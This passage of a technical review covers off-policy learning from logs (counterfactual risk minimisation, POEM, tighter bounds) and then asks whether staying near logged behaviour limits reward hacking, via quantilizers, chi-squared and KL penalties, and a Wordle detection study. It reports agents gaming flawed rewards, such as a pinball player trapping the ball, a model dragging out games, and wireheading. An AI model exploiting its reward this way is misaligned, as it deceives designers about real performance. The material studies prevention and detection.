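Maximising the estimate of $\bar V$ accounts for missing exploration but not sampling error. Swaminathan and Joachims observed that this error differs greatly between policies. A policy close to the logging policy has weights near 1 and a stable estimate, whereas the estimate for a policy that favours rarely tried actions depends on a few records with large weights. They accounted for this difference in the training objective and called the result *counterfactual risk minimisation* (CRM).

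Let $u_i=r_i\min\{M,w_i\}$ be the reward of record $i$ times its weight, with the weight capped at $M$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and at least 16 records, their theorem says that with probability at least $1-\gamma$, every policy in the class satisfies

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar u\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{18\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)\,Q}{n}}\;-\;\frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1}.$$

Here $\bar u$, the average of the $u_i$, is the IPS estimate with capped weights. The square-root term allows for sampling error and grows with the sample variance of the $u_i$, so it differs from policy to policy. The last term adds a further penalty that is larger for larger caps and shorter logs.

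The factor $Q=\log(10N/\gamma)$ accounts for the search over the policy class. Here $N$ is a covering number, roughly the number of policies in the class that are distinguishable, to a precision of $1/n$, by their capped weighted rewards on $2n$ records.

The constants are large. Even if all the policies looked alike ($N=1$), with a cap of 10 and 95% confidence, the last term would be 0.80 for a log of 1,000 records and 0.008 for 100,000, where rewards range from 0 to 1. If a network can set its probabilities for each record separately, $N$ grows exponentially and $Q$ linearly with the number of records $n$. The last term then never shrinks, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in the case where propensity overfitting is worst.

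CRM keeps the part of the bound that differs between policies and replaces the constants with an adjustable number $\lambda$. The learner maximises

$$\bar u-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)}{n}} .$$

This is no longer a guarantee, because $\lambda$ is tuned. In their experiments, Swaminathan and Joachims held back a quarter of the log and chose $\lambda$ using the plain IPS estimate on that quarter.

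**Rewards must run from 0 to 1.** Capping a weight removes some of that record's reward from the estimate. This cautiously lowers the estimate if the reward is positive, but raises it if the reward is negative. Negative rewards also favour policies that avoid the logged actions, and the variance penalty doesn't correct this because those policies' estimates have no variance. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore subtract the lowest possible reward from every reward and divide by the width of the range. The estimate then treats anything the log doesn't cover as if it earned the worst possible reward, though it still favours copying logged actions.

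### The five records again

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Four of the five logged answers are wrong, so they add nothing to the estimate, whatever their weights. For the logging policy, which answers at random, the weighted rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average and sample variance are both 0.2, so the penalty is $\lambda\sqrt{0.2/5}=0.2\lambda$. For the copying policy, the weighted reward of 1 becomes 10, which makes both the average and the penalty ten times as large.

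| Policy | Weighted rewards | CRM objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 − 0.2λ | 0.1 |
| Repeats all five logged answers, wrong elsewhere | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 − 2λ | 0.1 |
| Always right | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 − 2λ | 1 |
| Avoids all five logged answers, always wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copying policy and the perfect policy score the same at every value of $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, both score higher than the logging policy. When $\lambda$ is above 1, every policy that gives the one rewarded answer any probability has a negative objective, so the best-scoring policy gives the logged answers no probability.

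Capping doesn't help either. As a rule of thumb, Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting $M$ to the largest propensity divided by the smallest. Here that ratio is 1, so the first three policies in the table would all get 0.2 − 0.2λ.

The example is extreme because it has only one rewarded record, but Swaminathan and Joachims warn of both problems. If $M$ is too small, all policies get the same estimate, and if $\lambda$ is too large, a policy can score best by avoiding the logged actions. The variance penalty helps more when there are many rewarded records, because it then favours policies whose estimates don't depend on a few of them.

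### POEM in practice

POEM, the algorithm that applies CRM, trains models that give each output a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. The variance term is hard to optimize in small batches because the square root of a variance isn't a sum over records. POEM replaces the term with an upper bound that is a sum over records, and recomputes the bound after each pass through the log. On the TMC dataset, this reduced training time from about 950 seconds to 276. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) still calls the need for full passes through the log a drawback, and describes a later variant that estimates a similar penalty from random samples.

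Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on the labelling tasks that they later used for Norm-POEM. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs, with the full log used at each training step. "IPS" is the same algorithm with capped weights but no variance penalty. The last row shows results for a model trained on the correct labels.

| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
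| Possible labels per item | 6 | 14 | 22 | 4 |
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| IPS | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Trained on correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

On three of the four datasets, nearly all of the improvement came from IPS with capped weights. The penalty removed only about another 0.3% to 3% of the errors on those three, but 22% on TMC. The differences were statistically significant on every dataset. With small-batch training, the penalty mattered more on Scene, where IPS alone scored 1.519, barely better than the logging policy, and POEM scored 1.143.

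Swaminathan and Joachims also made the logging policy less and less random on LYRL. POEM kept finding improvements as long as some randomness remained. When almost none was left, it failed gracefully, doing about as well as a policy that always picks the logging policy's most likely answer.

### Adding a reward model

Bottou and colleagues also derive the doubly robust estimator, which uses weighted records to correct a reward model's predictions. They show that the estimator is valid when the propensities are correct, even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions leave smaller errors to multiply by the weights, which mainly narrows the outer confidence interval.

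No predictor can remove chance from an individual visitor's behaviour, though. In the first section's table of four visits, the IPS estimate would drop by 0.75 if visitor 4 had not clicked. The doubly robust estimate would drop by the same amount with any fixed reward model, because visitor 4's record keeps its weight of 3.

A learner can also use a *pessimistic reward model*, which subtracts a margin from each predicted reward to account for its uncertainty. The policy then picks the action with the highest remaining value. Suppose one article has a predicted reward of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01, and another has 0.55 with a standard error of 0.10. After subtracting two standard errors, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.35, so the policy shows the first. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, every margin is the same, so the choice doesn't change, but the estimated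 reward falls from 0.65 to 0.45, below the true 0.5.

The margin only protects against errors that it measures. Bastani and colleagues describe systematic errors in which training pulls predictions towards zero for options with little data. These errors can make a model's predictions wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Tighter bounds

Much of the work since 2015 aims at guarantees that are less wasteful than the original CRM bound.

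The covering number was one obvious thing to replace, because it penalizes every policy for the flexibility of the whole class and is often impossible to compute. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, replaced it using *PAC-Bayesian* analysis, which treats a policy as a probability distribution over fixed rules. The system draws a rule from the distribution, and the rule picks the action. The researcher chooses a reference distribution without looking at the training data, and the penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the learned distribution is from the reference. The logging policy is a natural reference, and in practice the penalty is then the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and the logging policy's.

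On two sets of labelled photographs, London and Sandler found this approach competitive with POEM's variance penalty and faster to train. They acknowledge that their bound may be looser than the CRM bound in some cases. They also note that a policy that avoids the logged actions can have zero variance without being close to the logging policy, as in the last row of the five-record table.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, worked in the opposite direction from earlier researchers. Instead of choosing an estimator and then deriving a bound for it, they derived a bound for a whole family of estimators and looked for the one that made it tightest. One version of their bound leads to capping. It also shows that capping the weight alone is only optimal when rewards are 0 or 1, and that otherwise one should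 cap the weight times the reward. A tighter version leads to a new estimator,

$$\hat V_{\eta}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1\eta\log\big(1+\eta\,w_i r_i\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the smoothing. With $\eta=0.1$, a weighted reward of 1 counts as 0.95, one of 10 counts as 6.9 and one of 1,000 counts as 46. A cap of 10 would have treated the last two as equal. For a policy fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

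$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V_\eta(\pi)-\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\eta\,n}.$$

Choosing among a finite number of candidate policies requires replacing $1/\delta$ in the bound with the number of candidates divided by $\delta$. The amount subtracted is still the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest smoothed estimate also has the highest lower bound. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* calls this implicit pessimism, because the caution is already built into the estimator and learning requires no separate penalty.

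Sakhi and colleagues measured how tight the bounds are by evaluating a good policy on logs of different lengths. The table expresses their results as the share of the policy's true reward that each bound could guarantee. Implicit exploration, a method from 2024, adds a constant to every propensity and divides by the sum.

| Bound | 256 records | 2,048 records | 16,384 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| For self-normalised IPS | 0% | 35% | 74% |
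| Behind CRM (capped weights) | 8% | 56% | 86% |
| Implicit exploration | 63% | 83% | 96% |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 64% | 84% | 97% |

Most of the progress on short logs came before logarithmic smoothing, which improves only slightly on implicit exploration for logs of that length. But Sakhi and colleagues prove that its bound is never looser than the one for implicit exploration.

They also tested policy selection, which matters more to an engineer. In 110 trials, they chose among a faulty logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies trained on the log. Selecting by the highest plain IPS or self-normalised estimate sometimes gave a policy worse than the logging policy, but selecting by lower bounds never did. Although more cautious, the smoothed bound found the best policy about as often as the self-normalised estimate.

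For training, where there are infinitely many candidates, Sakhi and colleagues add a PAC-Bayesian penalty. Across 200 scenarios, the learned policies achieved on average 37% of the possible improvement over the logging policy, and the bound could guarantee 26%. The proofs require weighted rewards that are never negative, so they don't cover the doubly robust estimator, whose corrections can be negative.

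**Less caution where there is little uncertainty.** The bounds for implicit exploration and logarithmic smoothing depend on the average *square* of the weighted rewards. If every weighted reward were close to 0.8, that average would be 0.64 although almost nothing would be uncertain. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, derive a bound whose width depends on the standard deviation instead, and which needs no tuning. Their construction imagines a gambler who tests a proposed value $\nu$ for the policy by staking a fraction $b$ of the current wealth on each record, which turns one unit of money into

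$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-b+b\,\frac{w_i r_i}{\nu}\Big).$$

If $\nu$ is the true value, each factor averages 1, so the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. If $\nu$ is too low, the money tends to grow. The smallest $\nu$ at which it hasn't grown twentyfold is therefore a 95% lower bound. The actual method spreads the initial money over many values of $b$, so nobody has to guess the right one.

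This bound suits choosing among a finite set of policies. For training, Ryu and colleagues propose a family of objectives that includes "freezing", which sets a record's contribution to zero when its weighted reward is too large. Freezing is close to what Bottou and colleagues did in 2012, and it worked best when data were scarce.

**Repeated deployment.** Most of these theorems cover one log and one training run, but companies often retrain and redeploy their policies. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) proves bounds for a policy that is retrained on all its past logs after each deployment. It also adjusts the estimator to make learning faster when the best action is clearly better than the second best. The paper's experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, kept the total number of records fixed and started from random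 guessing. Training once on the whole log gave an average reward of 0.21 out of a possible 0.8, while a hundred rounds of deployment and retraining gave 0.56. Each new policy took good actions more often, so the next log contained more useful records.

A hospital may prefer a treatment with a slightly lower average benefit if it rarely goes badly wrong. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the whole distribution of rewards under each policy and derive lower bounds for many measures of risk. Where the logging policy never took the new policy's action, their estimate can use the worst possible outcome. With $n$ logged records, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as for average rewards. Wan and colleagues assume that the records are independent, the propensities are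 known, and the logging policy covered the best policy's actions, though not necessarily those of every other candidate.

### What the guarantees leave out

Each of these theorems makes a guarantee about the reward recorded in the log. Suppose a news site logs a million visits, showing an exaggerated headline on half of them and an accurate one on the other half. Readers click on 30% of the exaggerated headlines and 20% of the accurate ones. The standard error of the IPS estimate for always exaggerating would be about 0.0007, so even a very conservative lower bound would be close to 0.30. CRM and its successors would all choose the exaggerated headline, and a longer log would give that choice stronger statistical support.

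The theorems also assume that people will respond to the new policy's actions as they responded to the same actions in the log. Haddouche and Sakhi have a version that lets the mix of contexts change over time, but they leave open whether training still converges to the best policy. Their model still assumes that the reward for a given action in a given context follows a fixed distribution.

The Bing comparison could not have tested this assumption. Bottou and colleagues randomly assigned individual page views to the groups, regardless of user, so that the experiment would match the isolation assumption. If lower reserves gradually taught people to ignore ads, the same people would have clicked less in both groups.

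## Does staying close to logged behaviour prevent reward hacking?

Staying close to logged behaviour limits the damage that a wrong reward can do, but only if the logging policy rarely took the actions that the reward overrates. We assume from here on that the estimate is exact, as if the log were infinite, and that the recorded reward is the only problem. The reward can rarely be made exploit-proof, so the remaining option is to restrict the policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recounts an earlier attempt to define an "unhackable" reward, in which only the true reward, up to scaling, met the definition.

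### Two bounds on the overstatement

Write $e(x,a)$ for the average recorded reward of an action minus its true reward, so that $e$ is positive when the action is overrated. A policy's *overstatement* is the average of $e$ over the actions it takes. If the policy only takes actions that the logging policy sometimes took, the multiplication and division behind IPS turn the overstatement into an average over the log:

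$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,e],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

Now suppose that no action becomes more than $M$ times as likely as in the log. Let $e^+$ equal $e$ for overrated actions and 0 for all others. Replacing $e$ with $e^+$ can only raise the average, and no weight exceeds $M$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,e]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,e^+]\;\le\;M\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^+].$$

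Call this the *cap bound*. Many policies have no such cap. For them, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a *mean-square bound*, which depends on the average squared weight and the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,e]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}.$$

A news site's log might contain 0.1% worthless headlines that earn a full point, with the reward right about everything else. The average overrating and the average squared error are then both 0.001. If weights are capped at 10, the new policy can show these headlines on at most 1% of visits, so the overstatement is at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. If instead the mean squared weight is 100, the overstatement is at most √(100 × 0.001), or about 0.32. A policy can come very close to that limit by showing these headlines on about 32% of visits, roughly 315 times as often as the log did. With no restriction,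 the overstatement could reach 1.

Since weights average 1, a cap of 10 also keeps the mean squared weight at or below 10. The mean-square bound would then allow an overstatement of 0.1, ten times what the cap bound allows. A cap protects better, but it also restricts the policy more. If the logging policy showed some readers their best article 1% of the time, a policy with a cap of 10 can show it to them at most 10% of the time.

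The average error in the cap bound must leave out underrated actions, because their errors can cancel those of overrated actions. If a reward overrates half the logged actions by 0.5 and underrates the other half by 0.5, its average error is zero. But if a policy takes only the overrated actions, the reward overstates the policy's value by 0.5, even though no weight exceeds 2.

To use either bound, designers need to know how badly the reward errs on the log. They can't learn this from the log alone, so someone has to check a sample of records against the true goal. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of missing an exploit that makes up 0.1% of the log, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 records.

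### Clipping the weights does not cap the policy

Clipping the weights, as in the previous section, changes a number in the estimate but not the policy's probabilities, so it is different from a cap on the policy.

Suppose readers click only on worthless headlines, which the old policy showed them on 0.1% of visits. One new policy shows them such a headline 1% of the time, for a weight of 10, and another shows them one every time, for a weight of 1,000. With weights clipped at 10, both policies have an expected estimate of 0.001 × 10 × 1 = 0.01. Once the policies are deployed, clicks overstate the true reward by 0.01 under the first and by 1 under the second. Because the clipped estimate was so low, the engineers might even welcome the second policy's unexpectedly high click rate.

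In *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*, Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020) describe how clipping affects training. Small changes to the policy don't change the contribution of a record whose weight exceeds the threshold, so that record has zero gradient. Training can therefore stall at a policy so far from the logging policy that every weight is clipped, with no gradient to move it further away or back.

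CRM's variance penalty favours policies close to the logged behaviour, but the penalty shrinks as the log grows, while an error in the reward stays the same size.

### Quantilizers

One policy with the cap built in is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the motivation with a program that has to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash.

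A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as human demonstrations or a logging policy. It ranks the actions by recorded reward and samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q=0.1$, it chooses from the best-scoring 10%. With $q=1$, it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0, it takes the highest-scoring action in the base distribution. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the cap bound applies with $M=1/q$.

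How often a quantilizer picks the worthless headlines depends heavily on $q$. If these headlines make up 0.1% of the base distribution and outscore everything else, it picks them 1% of the time with $q=0.1$, 10% of the time with $q=0.01$, and every time with $q=0.001$.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when a quantilizer's guarantee is useful. Carey assumes that designers know only a limit on the average error under the base distribution, where overrating and underrating can cancel. If the reward never underrates an action by more than some fixed amount, a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee of any policy. If it can underrate actions without limit, the quantilizer loses this advantage, because huge underratings could cancel out huge overratings in the average. Pure imitation is then the only safe choice unless overrating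 is limited. If it is, either imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed rewards. Programs trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it in all three. A pinball player, for instance, trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. The quantilizers got more true reward than these programs in every game. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. The guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers learned to imitate the top-scoring recordings instead of sampling from them exactly.

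Quantilizing might also make wireheading less likely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) argues that wireheading probably yields far more observed reward than normal operation. A program that picks at random among many acceptable options, instead of always choosing the one with the highest reward, may therefore wirehead less often. It could give up a lot of observed reward and still end up with more true reward.

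### Chi-squared penalties

Subtracting a penalty for distance from the log is a softer alternative to a cap. Laidlaw and colleagues derive such a penalty from the same inequality as the mean-square bound. They call a recorded reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the actions of some base policy, which here would be the logging policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

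Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages on the log, and let $r$ be their correlation. The recorded reward is then $r$ times the true reward plus an error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is uncorrelated with the true reward on the log. The new policy may seek out this error. How far it can raise the error's average depends on the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the mean squared weight minus 1:

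$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]-1 .$$

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. If the recorded reward rises by $G$ standard deviations and the true reward by $T$, then

$$T\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Suppose the recorded and true rewards have a correlation of 0.9, and a policy raises the recorded reward by one standard deviation. If the policy's mean squared weight is 3, it must have raised the true reward by at least 0.43 standard deviations. If its mean squared weight is 10, the lower bound is −0.34, so hacking is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train policies to maximise the recorded reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

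They compared this with the penalty commonly used for chatbots. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a chatbot on a reward model fitted to people's ratings, and usually subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the original chatbot. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three of the five test environments.

| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Glucose control (thousands) | Chatbot |
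|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on each action | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

Each penalty prevented the collapse on its own. Chi-squared has only a small advantage for the chatbot, and the chatbot's "true" reward was only a larger reward model. The figures are also for the best penalty strength, which was found using the true reward, and designers don't have that reward in practice.

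In the glucose simulation, a program gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in every decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in each action stays small despite this drift, so Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise differences in the situations the policy reaches. With logs of separate visits, comparing actions is enough as long as the isolation assumption holds. But if recommendations gradually change readers, small differences on each visit could also add up.

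Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the method. They train a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the recorded one. In the notation above, this gives

$$T\;\ge\;r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

$G^2$ is subtracted because a policy must move some distance from the log to raise the recorded reward at all, and that part of the distance can't also contribute to the error. For the policy with a mean squared weight of 3, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.43 to 0.46 standard deviations. In five simulated environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. With both methods, the guarantee holds only for policies that entirely avoid actions the base policy never took. A correlation measured on the log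 gives no information about those actions, so their true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

### When a KL penalty fails

KL divergence is the new policy's average of $\log w$, while chi-squared is its average of $w-1$. An action that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the first average and as 999 in the second. A policy can therefore favour very rare actions with only a small increase in KL divergence.

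Suppose one logged action in a million is overrated by 1,000 points, and a new policy takes such actions 1% of the time. The policy's estimated value is then 10 points too high. Its KL divergence from the logged behaviour is only 0.08, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100. With that chi-squared value, the mean-square bound on the overstatement is also about 10 points, which matches the actual error.

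*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for reward errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average recorded reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, with no more true reward than the base policy. The construction moves a probability of about $c/t$ to outputs whose recorded reward exceeds some high threshold $t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average recorded reward. Because heavy tails make such outputs less rare under the base policy, the KL divergence from this move shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows.

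Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. However, they expect real reward models to violate the independence assumption.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their scores are light-tailed in practice. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text that would get extreme scores. If a chatbot produced the best text they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 and its average score would rise by only 0.03 points, so the exploit wasn't worthwhile. However, the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain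 why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

The three kinds of restriction rest on different assumptions about the reward. A cap works if the average overrating on the log is finite, and a chi-squared restriction needs a finite average squared error. A KL restriction protects against unbounded errors only if extreme ones are exponentially rare. Clicks meet all three conditions because they are always 0 or 1, but revenue and viewing time can have heavy tails. Designers can limit such rewards to a fixed range, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this may introduce a new error. If a trading program's profits are clipped, for example, a huge loss lowers its reward no more than a loss at the lower limit.

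### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Staying close to the data can work so well that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied programs that learn from recordings of tasks in which each action affects what happens next. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The researchers replaced the rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The trained robots often still did much better than the policy that had produced the recordings, and sometimes better than robots trained on the correct rewards. Li and colleagues found similar effects with five algorithms on dozens of datasets.

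Li and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, these algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about situations missing from the data, so they learn to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible, a tendency the paper calls a survival instinct. Second, the recordings were biased in a helpful way. A recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly of robots that stayed upright, and a robot that tries to stay within the data learns not to fall.

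Both parts are necessary. Li and colleagues warn that if the bias conflicts with what the designers want, even a correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. Broader data can also make a program more sensitive to errors in the reward, because it makes more ways of behaving count as familiar.

Logs of separate visits offer little of this protection. A bad recommendation doesn't cut the recording short, and a policy stays within the data as long as it picks articles in the log. If careful editors had chosen all those articles, a policy trained on almost any reward would make acceptable recommendations. But the exploration that makes IPS reliable can also add bad articles to the log, and a policy trained on a wrong reward can learn to pick them.

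### Can distance from the log reveal hacking?

If hacking usually means doing something that the logging policy rarely did, engineers might be able to spot it from the weights. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted log:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the first section's table of four visits, the weights were 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 3, which gives an effective sample size of 1.7. Dividing by the number of records gives the relative effective sample size, here 43%. Since weights average about 1 on a long log, the relative effective sample size is roughly 1 divided by the mean squared weight, so it can also be used to calculate the mean-square bound. A relative effective sample size of 1% corresponds to a mean squared weight of 100, which allows an overstatement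 of up to 0.32 in the worthless headlines example.

Zenati and colleagues recommend rejecting any estimate whose relative effective sample size is below 1%, a rule from the statistician Art Owen. They tested it, together with a significance test, on simulated policies whose real performance they knew. Among 2,000 policies close to the logging policy, the self-normalised estimate led to 10 wrong decisions about whether a policy was an improvement, compared with 43 for IPS. The 1% rule was seldom needed on their simple simulations, and stricter thresholds eventually excluded good policies. With small datasets, discarding unreliable estimates made it much easier to choose between models.

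Engineers should compute the effective sample size on records not used for training. In the earlier five-record example, the policy that copied every logged answer has equal weights on all five records, so its effective sample size on them is 5, the maximum.

Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, used the mean weight to check a log of more than 103 million ads from the advertising company Criteo. Each ad was a banner with one to six products, which the logging policy had chosen partly at random. They tested blends of the logging policy and purely random choice, with an increasing share of random choice. The mean weight should have been 1, but for fully random choice it was 0.98 on one-product banners and 0.37 on five-product banners. With so many possible banners, a few extremely rare ones account for much of the weight,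 and even this log was too short to contain them.

The estimates for five-product banners were correspondingly poor. Criteo's policy got about 126 clicks per 10,000 banners. For a policy that picks products at random, IPS gave an estimate of 59 and self-normalised IPS gave 157. The second estimate would mean that random choice beats Criteo's system. The 99% confidence interval for the mean weight ran from about 0.26 to 0.49, well below the correct value of 1. Lefortier and colleagues limited their comparison of learning algorithms to one-product banners.

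All these checks test whether the log can support an estimate of the recorded reward. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (Roussel, August 2026) examined whether they can also tell hacking from harmless change. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word and learns after each guess which letters are in the right place and which belong elsewhere in the word. Roussel trained a small language model to play with a list of 156 words and logged 2,000 games in which it guessed a random word 15% of the time. The flawed reward gave more credit for letters in the wrong place than for letters in the right place. The true score was higher for faster solutions.

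Seven attempts to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning failed. In one, the model began dragging out games to collect more reward but stopped by the end of training. Roussel then wrote a script that exploited the reward and trained models to imitate it. The table compares some of the resulting policies with harmless ones. Its last column gives the share of a policy's guesses that the logging policy would have made almost only through random exploration. The original player had a true score of 0.256 and a recorded reward of 0.396. The scores come from slightly different sets of games.

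| Policy | True score | Recorded reward | Estimate from the log | Relative effective sample size | Share of unusual guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.255 | 0.39–0.40 | 0.397 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Genuine improvement | 0.527 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse on both measures | 0.172 | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Mild hacker | 0.101 | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.207 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
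| Extreme hacker | 0.047 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The effective sample size fell to 0.00 for every policy that hacked the reward, but it also fell to 0.03 for the policy that had become much better at Wordle without hacking. That is below the threshold of 0.05 that Roussel had fixed in advance. Owen's 1% rule would have separated the improved policy from the hackers, but choosing a threshold after seeing the results proves little. A worse policy passed the 0.05 threshold, and its estimate was accurate.

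Roussel then looked for a measure that would signal hacking and not just distance from the log, by comparing the hacker that solved more games with a harmless policy whose weights varied about as much. Some measures, including effective sample size, separated the two perfectly. To count as specific to hacking, a measure also had to track the gap between recorded and true reward clearly more closely than it tracked distance from the log, and none of the six did. Effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 where it needed 0.50, but even that figure is doubtful because Roussel had to estimate the gap with the hacker's own unreliable weights.

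The share of unusual guesses looks more promising, since it was at most 0.05 for the harmless policies and at least 0.15 for the hackers. Roussel treats it as a way to decide which policies to test first, not as a detector. The study used one random seed and a model with half a billion parameters, and all the hackers learned the same exploit from scripts. Nobody has yet tested the two cases most likely to contradict this pattern, a harmless policy that often makes unusual guesses and a hacker that rarely does.

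### Exploits the log already contains

A policy can hack its reward through actions that look ordinary in the logs. The news site in the earlier example showed exaggerated headlines on half its visits, and 30% of readers clicked on them, while 20% clicked on accurate ones. If everyone who clicked on an accurate headline found the article worthwhile, but only a third of those who clicked on an exaggerated one did, always exaggerating would raise the recorded reward from 0.25 to 0.30 and lower the true reward from 0.15 to 0.10.

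No weight in this log exceeds 2, the mean weight is 1, the relative effective sample size is 50%, and the policy never does anything unusual. The bounds are still correct, but they offer no protection. The reward overrates exaggerated headlines by 0.2, so the average overrating on the log is already 0.1. Both bounds allow an overstatement of 0.2, which is the actual overstatement. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because the headlines with the higher recorded reward have the lower true reward. Designers could discover this by asking a sample of readers whether the article was worth their time, but not by looking at the weights.

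Retraining can also turn a rare exploit into a common one. In the earlier example, worthless headlines made up 0.1% of the log. If the site retrains after every deployment, each time with a cap of 10 relative to the latest log, their share can rise to 1% in the first round, 10% in the second and 100% in the third. The relative effective sample sizes would be about 93%, 55% and 10%, so every round would easily pass the 1% rule. Measuring the cap against the original log would permanently limit the exploit's share to 1%, but it would limit every real improvement in the same way.

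## What have models trained on real users' feedback learned to exploit?

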